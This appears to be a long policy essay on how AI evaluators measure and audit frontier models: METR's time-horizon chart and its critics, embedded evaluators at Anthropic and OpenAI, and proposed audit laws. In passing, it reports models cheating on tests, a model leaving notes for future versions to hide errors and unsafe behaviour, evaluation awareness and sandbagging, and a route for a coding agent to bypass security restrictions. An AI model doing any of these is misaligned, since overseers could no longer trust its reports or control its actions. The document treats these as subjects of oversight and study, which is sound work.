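| Correcting for errors in human times | Best models fall perhaps 30%, but anywhere from 0% to 60% is possible |
| Capping all tasks at eight hours | Recent models fall 10% to 15% |

One awkward finding is that better performance can lower a model's score. Opus 4.6 occasionally failed very easy tasks, and the formula could fit those failures only by flattening the whole curve. When the researcher altered the data so that the model passed every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9.

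The published confidence intervals already accounted for the largest source of uncertainty, the choice of tasks, and most of the alternatives also fell within them. But the intervals were very wide, and people who quote a time horizon usually leave them out.

METR had also begun to run out of hard tasks. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called even the enlarged suite "nearly saturated", meaning that the best models passed too many of its tasks for the test to tell them apart. In May METR added a notice to its chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. A month later, GPT-5.6 Sol received three incompatible estimates. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* compared this to a bathroom scale that reads 130 pounds when you are barefoot and over 3,000 when you wear boots. METR could have published only the lowest estimate, 11.3 hours, because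 its standard method produced that figure.

Because the data are public, outsiders can look for errors that METR missed. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) recalculated the horizons of 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, and found that tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

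In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) tested how much METR's results depend on the human completion times. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation tried, but the individual horizons changed more. Counting the humans' failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had assigned stronger people to harder tasks, which might change the trend itself, and asked METR for the data. These checks support using the chart to judge the pace of progress, but not to rank two models with similar horizons.

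METR's staff have also revised forecasts in public. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR researcher wrote that it was no longer very plausible that agents would still fail half of 24-hour tasks at the end of 2026.

Nobody seems to have measured whether this approach earns trust. The best evidence is the tone of METR's technical critics, who often praise it while criticizing its work in detail. But they are the readers most likely to notice a correction and value it. A voter who hears only that METR "got its numbers wrong" could easily trust it less.

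### Objections to the measure

Critics have complained most about how few tasks METR's time horizons are based on. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the best models of 2025 had horizons of one to four hours, a range in which METR then had only 14 tasks. The topics of the tasks were public, so a developer could train its model on similar problems and raise its score, perhaps without meaning to. The January 2026 suite has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had measured human times for only five of them.

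In a reply to *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, one of the original paper's authors said that METR had made about as few tasks as it could while keeping the error bars acceptable, because good tasks are expensive to make. To limit gaming, METR keeps about 85% of the tasks private. When Opus 4.6 did unusually well on the public ones, METR asked Anthropic whether it had trained on them, and Anthropic said no. METR can't verify that answer, but it published the lower private-only score so that readers could choose which score to use.

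Critics also object to the 50% bar, since few employers would keep someone who failed half the time. METR also publishes 80% horizons, which are far shorter (a little over an hour for Opus 4.6). It says it can't measure a 99% horizon accurately because that would take many more very short tasks, and one broken task could spoil the result. METR expects horizons at higher bars to follow the same trend, because the 50% and 80% trends are similar. Which bar matters depends on the danger. A 50% success rate is alarming enough for hacking, because a hacker can try again after a failure, but a hospital needs a rate much closer to 99%.

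The original time-horizon measurements also covered a narrow range of subjects. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the idea to other fields, including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs. Horizons there also grew exponentially, though from very different levels, and METR warned that some of the data were less robust. METR now expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

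A harder problem is that a computer can't score everything that matters, even within software. METR found that its agents did much worse when people judged the work as a whole. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented a new round of tests. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, the tests included much longer tasks and some that called for judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has long doubted claims of imminent superintelligence, welcomed the more creative tests and said that much more work was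 needed. METR had added the kind of task its critics were asking for, and the results partly supported those critics.

METR has the weakest answer to evaluation awareness, which is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, asked models to tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of ordinary use. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. People scored 0.92. A model that recognises a test could hide its abilities, which would make its measured time horizon too short. It could also behave unusually well, which would distort a safety test more than a skill test.

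METR's main defence against deceptive models is to read their reasoning. In its August 2025 report on GPT-5, METR said that the model sometimes correctly identified the exercise as a test. But developers usually keep the full reasoning text from the public, so METR needs their cooperation to see it. METR is most independent when it works without that cooperation, but deceptive models are then harder to catch, which weakens the case for relying on public measurement alone.

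### When the test itself goes wrong

A badly built test can hurt people, which is more serious than misleading them with a miscalculated time horizon. In 2026 several security tests of AI models were misconfigured, and the models reached real systems outside the intended environment. Public accounts attributed the misconfigurations to the contractor Irregular.

The neutral view still works if evaluators report such failures as fully as METR reported its faulty penalty. That will be harder because a contractor's mistake may involve a client's secrets, an outside victim and possible legal claims, which are all reasons to say little. METR could fix its chart without asking anyone because the mistake was in its own public analysis. Evaluators who ask developers to disclose accidents will also look hypocritical if they are slow to disclose their own.

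### One number, opposite policies

In a January 2026 METR note on the measure's limits, one of the original paper's main authors wrote that many people overstate the measure's precision and draw conclusions the evidence doesn't fully support (METR (2026)). The note was meant to discourage such claims, but METR can't stop people from making them.

METR's November assessment of Anthropic is the clearest case. It concluded that AI capabilities there were advancing roughly twice as fast as before, mostly because AI was helping with the research. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi took this as a sign that time was running out and raised the option of stopping the companies. His *Quickly, There's No Time* reports that, in the weeks after the assessment, Paul Christiano, a researcher on OpenAI's board, called for a pause. Naam cited the same assessment to argue against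 expecting superintelligence soon, and demanded that Anthropic publish its data. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes another sceptic, who complained that the report "is missing too much".

People also draw different conclusions from METR's time horizon chart. In *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, Richard Hanania describes a critic who extrapolated from METR's results and other measures to very short timelines. Hanania, who regards AI as a normal technology and prefers to look at markets, answered with Naam's criticism of the charts. Even people who agree that progress is fast can disagree about what to do. One official might see time horizons doubling every few months as a reason to slow down, and another as a reason to build faster than China.

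Legislators on every side can use METR's measurements because the measurements don't settle which policy is right. METR can tell a legislator that a time-horizon estimate is uncertain by a factor of two, or that a quotation left out the error bars. If it also said which bill the estimate supports, it would be taking a side, and legislators on the other side would have a reason to stop quoting METR.

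## Second view: work inside the companies

Public measurement can start only when outsiders can use a model. Supporters of the second view think this is often too late, because by then the developer has trained the model, used it on the company's own code and made most of the choices that determine how dangerous it is. They want embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer temporarily, see its internal systems and question its staff. On this view, evaluators gain influence by knowing things that decision makers need and can't learn from anyone else outside the company.

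### What a finished model can't show

Apollo Research makes the most detailed case, probably because scheming is hard to catch from outside. In May, Apollo Research (2026) argued that ordinary testing is less reliable when models recognise tests, so evaluators need "white-box" access, which lets them examine a model's internal workings as well as its answers.

Training records can contain evidence of problems that are hard to detect in the finished model. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a scorer rewards the better attempts, and training makes the rewarded behaviour more common. If the scorer accidentally gives full marks to attempts that conceal a mistake, the model learns to conceal mistakes. An evaluator who has the attempts, the rewards and the model's reasoning can search for that pattern directly, while one who has only the final model must guess which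 situations will trigger it.

Something similar happened while OpenAI was training GPT-5.6 Sol. The model began leaving instructions that advised future versions of itself to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Outsiders depended on OpenAI to publish this finding, which it did.

A developer can't publicly prove that its training was sound without revealing details it wants to keep from competitors. Apollo Research proposes that an independent party review the sensitive material and publish only the conclusion. Apollo concedes that developers know far more about their own training runs than an outsider could. But spotting scheming takes different skills from building models, and one evaluator could develop those skills by working with several developers, if enough of them took part.

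Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) turns this into a procedure. The developer makes a specific safety claim, the evaluator tries to verify or falsify it using evidence from inside the company, and the public gets the result. Apollo warned that the exercise might "not amount to much" if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if developers gave the evaluators' findings little weight.

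Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) starts from accountability instead. The company writes that it wants to answer publicly for its decisions but can't publish everything behind them, because some of the information would help malicious actors and some, such as details of training and computing power, is commercially sensitive. Evaluators can see that material and tell the public what they conclude from it. Anthropic says it aims to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own.

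The best evidence for this view comes from models that the public couldn't use. METR's November assessment of Anthropic covered three unreleased models that finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Zvi points out that anyone looking only at public models could argue that the rate of progress hadn't changed, apart from one jump. Anthropic had published an estimate that its models were improving 1.7 times as fast as before, and METR's estimate, which included newer internal models, was 1.9. Even with good tests, an official who relied on public models would have had a much weaker case for acceleration.

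Auditors outside the companies can also make useful findings. SecureBio found Sol's weak refusals by giving the model biology prompts, and OpenAI could act on that result without any debate about training. Ordinary testing works reasonably well for dangers that appear when customers use a model, but inside access matters more for dangers that arise in training or in the developer's own use of its models.

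### Thin access in 2023 and 2024

METR's early tests of GPT-4 and Claude in 2023 came with no formal commitment to future access, and METR later called them "informal pre-deployment evaluation procedures". Its staff said that judging GPT-4 reliably would require permission to fine-tune the model and access to the final version. Fine-tuning means training a model further, which can bring out abilities that ordinary prompts miss.

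Public information in 2024 suggested that METR had received no special access since those first tests, though many people in AI safety assumed that it had gone on to test each new model before release. Google gave outside groups an early version of Gemini 1.5 Pro for several weeks that year and let them switch off its safety filters, but they could only send the model messages and read its replies. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico that pre-deployment testing was "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". One mundane difficulty was that a developer had to keep an unreleased model running for outsiders while its own engineers were rebuilding the systems around it.

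Researchers were already asking for more access. Apollo Research's *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) introduced a joint paper arguing that evaluators who see only a model's inputs and outputs can show what it does but not why.

Auditors got access to companies' written safety arguments before they got access to offices and computers. METR reviewed a pilot risk report that Anthropic wrote in 2025, and much of the evidence METR considered was also in the public version. In March 2026 METR announced that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and had found several new vulnerabilities. That summer OpenAI let in one researcher each from METR and Redwood Research. They could read internal code and talk to some technical staff, but OpenAI employees accompanied them on site, and the devices they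 used never left the building, CNA reported.

### From pledge to contract

On September 12, 2026, Amodei pledged to give embedded evaluators employee-level access to Anthropic, and Altman promised the same at OpenAI. Amodei said evaluators should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI agreed that evaluators should have "editorial independence", according to Reuters. OpenAI added that developers and assessors should agree on scope and access before testing starts, and that developers should be able to protect sensitive information.

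Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as October 5 both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. One of them said that by October 8 Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it already knew had control over their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said that it wasn't asking to approve whole reports, and that its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions.

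METR and Redwood had just worked at OpenAI on stricter terms, which did not let them disclose redactions on their own. Reuters also saw a contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. If a contract defines "confidential" broadly enough, a developer with the right to redact can come close to editing the evaluator's report.

Evaluators had set out their own minimum conditions in September, in an open letter that more than 200 researchers signed, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI. The signatories want independent control of findings, broad access to the companies and protection from retaliation. Because companies grant access voluntarily, a company could retaliate for an embarrassing report simply by not renewing the evaluator's contract.

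On October 14 METR proposed its own terms, asking developers to allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access, according to Reuters. Its published approach to transparency specifies that METR wants the right to disclose whether a developer removed anything, and whether any finding depended significantly on what was removed. The second disclosure is probably more useful to readers, because almost every report from inside a company will have something missing, and they need to know whether the conclusion depends on it.

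### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic announced its terms the next day. It is building a system with three levels of access.

Evaluators at the first level do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio is at this level, reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights afterwards. Second-level evaluators receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic may redact parts of their reports, but they may challenge the redactions publicly. Third-level evaluators have similar publication rights and almost as much access as an employee.

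In October, METR was the only evaluator at the third level. When Anthropic chose Faculty, Accenture's AI business, in September, the two companies had not yet agreed on what Faculty could see or how it would report. Anthropic said in October that its partnerships with organizations other than METR were at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights.

Anthropic gave six METR employees company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. It also encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. METR can publish its assessments of risks, incidents and safety practices without prior approval. Anthropic may redact only narrowly defined kinds of information, and CNA's *Anthropic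 grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* lists customer data, legally privileged information and certain details of model architecture among them. METR can say publicly that it disagrees with a redaction, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

These terms are much better for METR than those it accepted weeks earlier. In September, METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 with ten business days of access through an API, the interface programmers use to send requests to a model. METR wrote a summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final version for Anthropic's system card.

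It is less clear how the narrow redaction categories will work in practice, because a description of a training method could be an architectural detail, a trade secret, the main evidence for a safety finding, or all three at once.

### OpenAI's November agreements

On November 16 OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire for what it called a first phase. Each has a separate job.

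Apollo will put six people inside OpenAI for four months. They will assess four claims from OpenAI's announcement, quoted by Zvi: that training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers, that strong tests don't bring out such behaviour, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. This puts Apollo's own procedure into practice, and evidence from inside OpenAI could contradict the claims.

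METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed. It can query versions of the model saved during training, read records of the model's attempts and choose its own priorities within that run. OpenAI and METR have also agreed in principle on another test of the company's monitoring. Transluce will examine OpenAI's alignment evaluations for gaps, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models during training and publish some of its findings, but its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, so its work is closer to technical help than to public oversight.

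Apollo's terms are the most detailed of the four. OpenAI limits Apollo's access to the agreed claims, specific models and set periods. OpenAI may withhold information that is technically infeasible to provide, or whose release would threaten security or intellectual property, but it has agreed not to withhold data merely because they make it look bad. Apollo will publish two reports, one on training incentives and one on tests, internal use and detection. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them.

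Under an unusual rule, Apollo can publish what OpenAI employees tell it only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer mentions that a monitor was off during part of a training run, Apollo might be able to confirm this from a log. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

The rule is defensible because an engineer may misremember and a report shouldn't rest on hearsay. But it also lets OpenAI decide whether to confirm the facts that are hardest to find in documents. Careful readers of the report will learn that something is missing, but people who see only a headline about it probably won't.

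| Arrangement | Access | Duration | Who approves publication | What the developer may remove | Can the evaluator disclose removals? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI | Internal code, documents and some technical staff, with an escort | July 21 to August 11 | Both sides agreed to a broad public summary only | Sensitive information | Not on their own |
| METR's study of AI research at Anthropic | Data on training, computing power and unreleased models, plus staff interviews | August 12 to October 29 | METR, after redactions | Any non-public information | Yes, and whether findings depended on them |
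| METR's embedded team at Anthropic | Close to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams | Announced October 15 and continuing | METR, after redactions | Narrowly defined categories | Yes, and METR can dispute them |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | One chapter of a risk report | One review | Anthropic | Potentially anything, since Anthropic approves the text | Right reported only for higher tiers |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Agreed claims, models and periods, plus approved staff | Four months | Apollo, after redactions | Confidential information, including evidence | Yes, and how they affect the conclusions |

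The right to disclose removals spread quickly. METR and Redwood lacked it at OpenAI in the summer, but Apollo had it there by November. Access to staff still varies widely between the two companies.

### Why evaluators need to talk to staff

Documents help evaluators answer questions they already know to ask. Employees also "help you find your blind spots", said Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). The investigators of the Hugging Face attack didn't get a more complete set of transcripts until the last of their three visits to OpenAI, after they had noticed gaps in the data. An engineer who knew how OpenAI stored its transcripts could have pointed out the gaps on the first day.

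At OpenAI, Apollo may talk only to employees the company has approved, though it can suggest names. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. An unapproved employee therefore can't raise a concern with Apollo in confidence, which is a serious limit if the concern is about management.

OpenAI made this subject more sensitive when it dismissed three safety researchers around the beginning of October. Tomek Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation. Mikita Balesni, a founding member of Apollo, worked on tests for misalignment and on keeping models' reasoning readable. Jasmine Wang helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough.

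OpenAI said of the AI safety researchers it fired that "a thorough investigation found they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*). A company has a legitimate interest in enforcing such rules. Trust between a developer and an evaluator also depends on these rules, because a developer that can't control what its staff share will probably invite fewer outside evaluators.

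In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to OpenAI's safety committees, Korbak, Wang and Balesni denied leaking a story about new model designs to The Information, a technology news site. They wrote that OpenAI was still developing its policies during the Hugging Face investigation, and that Korbak had tried to follow them as they were at the time. Balesni had been negotiating with other companies about keeping models' reasoning readable. They said that board members and senior executives knew about this, and that he took care to remove sensitive details from what he shared.

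According to the letter, Wang had been given access to an executive's email account for recruiting, accidentally opened a sensitive message there, and reported it within minutes. Her case was unrelated to evaluators.

OpenAI has called its policies clear, but the researchers say the rules were still changing. Outsiders can't settle the dispute without seeing the policies, the messages and the findings of OpenAI's investigation. Either way, the fear that Balesni described among his former colleagues makes it harder for an evaluator to learn from them. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to set out how staff may work with outside safety organisations, and not to use the dismissals as a reason to limit auditors' access. Six weeks later OpenAI brought in outside assessors, including METR, so the dismissals didn't end the partnerships as the three had feared.

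### The companies' case for secrecy

Developers worry most that an evaluator will carry their methods to a competitor. Reuters reported that the talks in October covered two precautions. Developers' employees could watch embedded teams at work, or evaluators embedded at one company could be barred from working at another at the same time.

Both precautions would have drawbacks. An employee is unlikely to criticise a manager while a colleague watches, so observation conflicts with METR's request for private interviews. A ban on working at two companies would undermine Apollo's argument that evaluators can pool expertise across developers. METR now has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so the companies evidently haven't imposed such a ban on whole organisations, but they could still apply one to individual staff.

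Evaluators also have confidential information to protect. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that a developer that sees an evaluator's private test questions can compromise the test. They argue that access arrangements should protect both sides. METR says it already takes precautions with developers' information and that its staff refer to unreleased models by codename.

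After METR published its November assessment, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the heavy redactions in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check. But he said that revealing exactly what was speeding up Anthropic's research would be commercially damaging and would risk giving others "a roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the dangers METR worried about.

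That reasoning is plausible, but Anthropic also had strong commercial reasons to guard its methods, regardless of the safety argument, because it was preparing to sell shares to the public that month. The redacted facts matter to policy because officials need to know what is causing the acceleration to judge whether it will continue. Competitors would like to know the same thing. A confidential briefing for officials could solve part of this problem, but the public would still have to rely on METR's word.

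### Does OpenAI's pilot keep Altman's promise?

Altman promised ongoing, employee-like access. Von Arx argues that the November agreements fall well short, because the assessors' scopes are very narrow and only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees. None of them can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She asks people to imagine being an "employee" with no Slack who could discuss company information only with approved colleagues.

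At Anthropic, by comparison, METR's November assessment drew on interviews and on informal Slack polls in which employees estimated how much AI had sped up their work. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, but it could examine them itself.

Zvi welcomes the pilot and calls the four organisations good choices, but he thinks it doesn't meet Altman's commitment. He notes that OpenAI tied the agreements to the White House accord, whose terms are much less demanding, and didn't mention the September pledge. He hopes the pilot is a step towards full access.

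OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. Apollo called the pilot an ambitious first step, though it has more to gain from staying on good terms with OpenAI than an outside critic does.

The critics are right that a four-month project on agreed claims with approved staff falls short of the pledge of ongoing, employee-like access. OpenAI can fairly reply that it has gone further than it did in the summer, when it admitted two researchers under escort and let them publish only a summary. METR's freedom to set its own priorities within OpenAI's largest training run could also be more valuable than general access to the building, if the run contains something that OpenAI missed.

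Anthropic's arrangement comes closer to the promise, but it is small. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Anthropic had compared its evaluators to the examiners regulators place inside large banks. Krell answered that banks get whole teams of examiners, with rotating staff and decades of established procedure. He expects METR's six evaluators to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. His company sells security services, so he isn't a neutral observer, but the difference in staffing is hard to dispute.

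### What evaluators have published from inside

METR's assessment of AI research at Anthropic is the most important publication so far. It shows what an evaluator can learn from 11 weeks with internal data and staff. McCandlish said the assessment began before the September pledge and was separate from it, so it doesn't test the new embedded terms.

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate that the pace of progress had roughly doubled. The estimate covers well-specified tasks and compares October 2026 with the period from March 2024 to October 2025. The true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause, and attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, again with wide uncertainty. In the Slack polls, employees estimated that the latest internal model let them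 work up to 12 times faster, but METR pointed out that they had put little effort into their answers and that one person's productivity isn't the same as the company's.

METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop further progress over the next 12 months, but said that it wasn't confident in this conclusion and that its understanding of possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the work. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, which at least shows readers where the redactions left gaps.

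A companion review found a difference between the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report that nobody could have found from public documents. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though less than twofold. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the company's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that it added, "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". The public statement wasn't false, since Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. But METR calculated that one of the company's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

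The difference matters because Anthropic had set an early warning threshold for accelerating research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but said it was plausible that they had already crossed this threshold. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who read her colleagues' work, went further and wrote that Anthropic seemed to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

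An earlier inside review was also critical. In May METR (2026) reviewed the same part of Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other faults, Anthropic had relied on a staff survey whose sample size and wording meant it provided little evidence about the overall risk. Anthropic kept working with METR afterwards and gave it more access, which is some evidence that an evaluator can criticise a developer without losing access.

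The work at OpenAI produced more concrete and less public findings. Besides the flaw that could have hidden agents' actions from monitoring, METR and Redwood found a potential way for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to bypass security restrictions and act with its user's full permissions. OpenAI said the findings helped it strengthen its safeguards as it expanded the monitoring system. Embedded evaluation seems best suited to this kind of influence, since an engineer can fix a flaw within days of hearing about it.

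Neither METR's embedded team at Anthropic nor the four organisations at OpenAI seem to have published any findings under the new terms by the start of December 2026. Apollo announced its four-month pilot without saying when the work would start.

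## Third view: make independent audits a legal duty

No law requires OpenAI to renew Apollo's four-month pilot or Anthropic to keep METR's team in its offices. Supporters of the third view want to take that choice away from developers. They argue that findings have influence when the law requires developers to commission them, someone to read them, and the company to answer for what they show. A critical report that a regulator must receive on a fixed date can matter even if no journalist writes about it.

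California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act already require large developers to publish a "frontier AI framework", which describes how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks from their most capable models. But the law firm Akerman points out that neither state has a clear way to check that a developer follows its framework.

Two nonprofits have done much of the thinking about how to fill that gap. AVERI has concentrated on what an audit should examine, and Fathom on how governments should license the auditors. Fathom is also one of AVERI's funders, according to Brundage.

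### What AVERI wants an auditor to examine

AVERI's proposal comes from Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, whose many coauthors include staff of METR, Apollo, Transluce and Fathom. They want audits to cover four kinds of risk:

- people misusing a model, for example to carry out cyberattacks
- models behaving in ways that nobody intended
- theft of, or tampering with, models and data
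- harms that grow out of people's relationships with AI, such as emotional dependence.

They compared this list with the 300 most recent entries in a public database of AI incidents. The list covered every case that involved general-purpose AI and serious harm. For each risk, the auditor would assess the developer against its own policies, the law and good practice in the industry.

The auditor would examine the whole company, because a correct finding about one model can still mislead. A developer usually has many versions of a model at once, and an audit of the public chatbot may miss an internal version with wider permissions. If the developer loosens a filter a week after the audit, the result may no longer hold. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still cause harm once other software lets it take many actions in a row. A company can also protect its public product well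 but leave the model itself easy to steal, and a thief could then run it without safeguards.

Auditors need to examine a company's computing hardware and decision-making as well as its models. Records of computing use can reveal a large training run that nobody mentioned, and interviews can reveal that staff cut corners. Brundage and colleagues also want each audit conclusion to list its assumptions and to expire when one of them stops being true. The company's board and executives, and sometimes a regulator, would get the full report, while the public might get a summary or a redacted version.

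### Four levels of assurance

Two audits can reach the same favourable conclusion on very different evidence. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers know how far they can rely on an audit's result.

| Level | Length | What the auditor can see | What the audit could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model through an API, its reasoning text, and some internal documents | Differences between documents and practice, undisclosed systems, any deliberate concealment |
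| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some of a model's internal workings, samples of training logs, records of decisions and computing use, staff in several departments | Problems in areas the auditor didn't sample, hidden training runs, sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, training data, processes and decisions, and all relevant staff | Deception that defeats the monitoring itself or involves several parties |
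| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks and short-notice inspections, with several independent teams | Evasion techniques that no expert yet knows about |

The levels differ mainly in how much the auditor has to trust the company. At AAL-1, the auditor largely accepts the company's statements and might conclude that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, the auditor tests the statements, for example by repeating a sample of the company's evaluations, but still assumes that nobody is actively deceiving it. An AAL-3 auditor could say that no undisclosed training run above a certain size had taken place, because it would have records of the company's computing power. AAL-4 is for readers of the audit who expect cheating, and Brundage and colleagues think the United States and China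 might need it to verify an agreement on AI safety.

They recommend AAL-1 for frontier developers in general and AAL-2 soon for the leading companies. In January 2026 they expected AAL-2 to be possible by mid-year. They thought AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, but only with heavy investment, and they were very unsure about both dates. They count METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report among the first AAL-1 audits. METR had access closer to AAL-2 for its later study of AI research at Anthropic, though that study covered one question rather than the company's safety practices as a whole.

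Besides legislation, AVERI wants insurers to consider audits when they set prices, and governments to require audits of the AI systems they buy. Brundage thinks requiring government approval before an AI system is released will "rarely if ever" be the right approach. Under his version of the duty, a company would have to give an auditor access but wouldn't need to wait for permission to release a model.

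### How Fathom's verification organisations would work

Fathom wants governments to license private "independent verification organisations" (IVOs), which would compete to check developers. In July 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act. Fathom welcomed it as the most complete federal framework so far for such a system.

Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), an organisation would first apply for a licence from a new under secretary in the Commerce Department. It would have to report where its money comes from and demonstrate its independence from the AI industry. It would also submit a plan that sets out its tests and metrics, its staff's qualifications, and its procedure for making a developer fix problems. The plan would have to explain how the tests will keep up with the technology.

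The bill sets the goal of reducing catastrophic risk enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh the risk that remains, and it lets each IVO propose how to measure this. It defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident of certain kinds, such as a model escaping its developer's control, kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The under secretary could license an applicant only after finding every part of its plan adequate for the bill's goal. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, likes this arrangement because it keeps detailed technical standards out of the statute. But two competent IVOs could easily disagree, because weighing a model's benefits against a small chance of disaster is as much a value judgement as a technical one.

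The IVO would then examine the developer's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards, and judge whether they are good enough. This is harder than checking whether the developer follows its own framework, because a company can fully comply with a weak one. Under the bill, a separate auditor would check compliance each year.

If the IVO finds a deficiency, it prescribes a correction and checks that the developer makes it. The under secretary must revoke an IVO's licence if a model it verified turns out to lack adequate safeguards, unless the IVO had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. This rule should discourage lenient verdicts, but it also gives IVOs a reason to recommend every fix they can think of to protect their licences.

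Fathom had less success attaching legal consequences to audits in California. It was the source of SB 813, according to the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026). Earlier versions of the bill, which CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) preserves, would have let the state's attorney general authorise private bodies to certify AI models as safe. If a certified model then injured someone, a court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. This would have given developers a strong reason to seek certification, but also to look for the easiest certifier. Legislators removed the presumption. Under the final law, an audit is relevant evidence in such a lawsuit but doesn't settle it, and nobody has to hire an IVO.

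### The laws, bills and pledges compared

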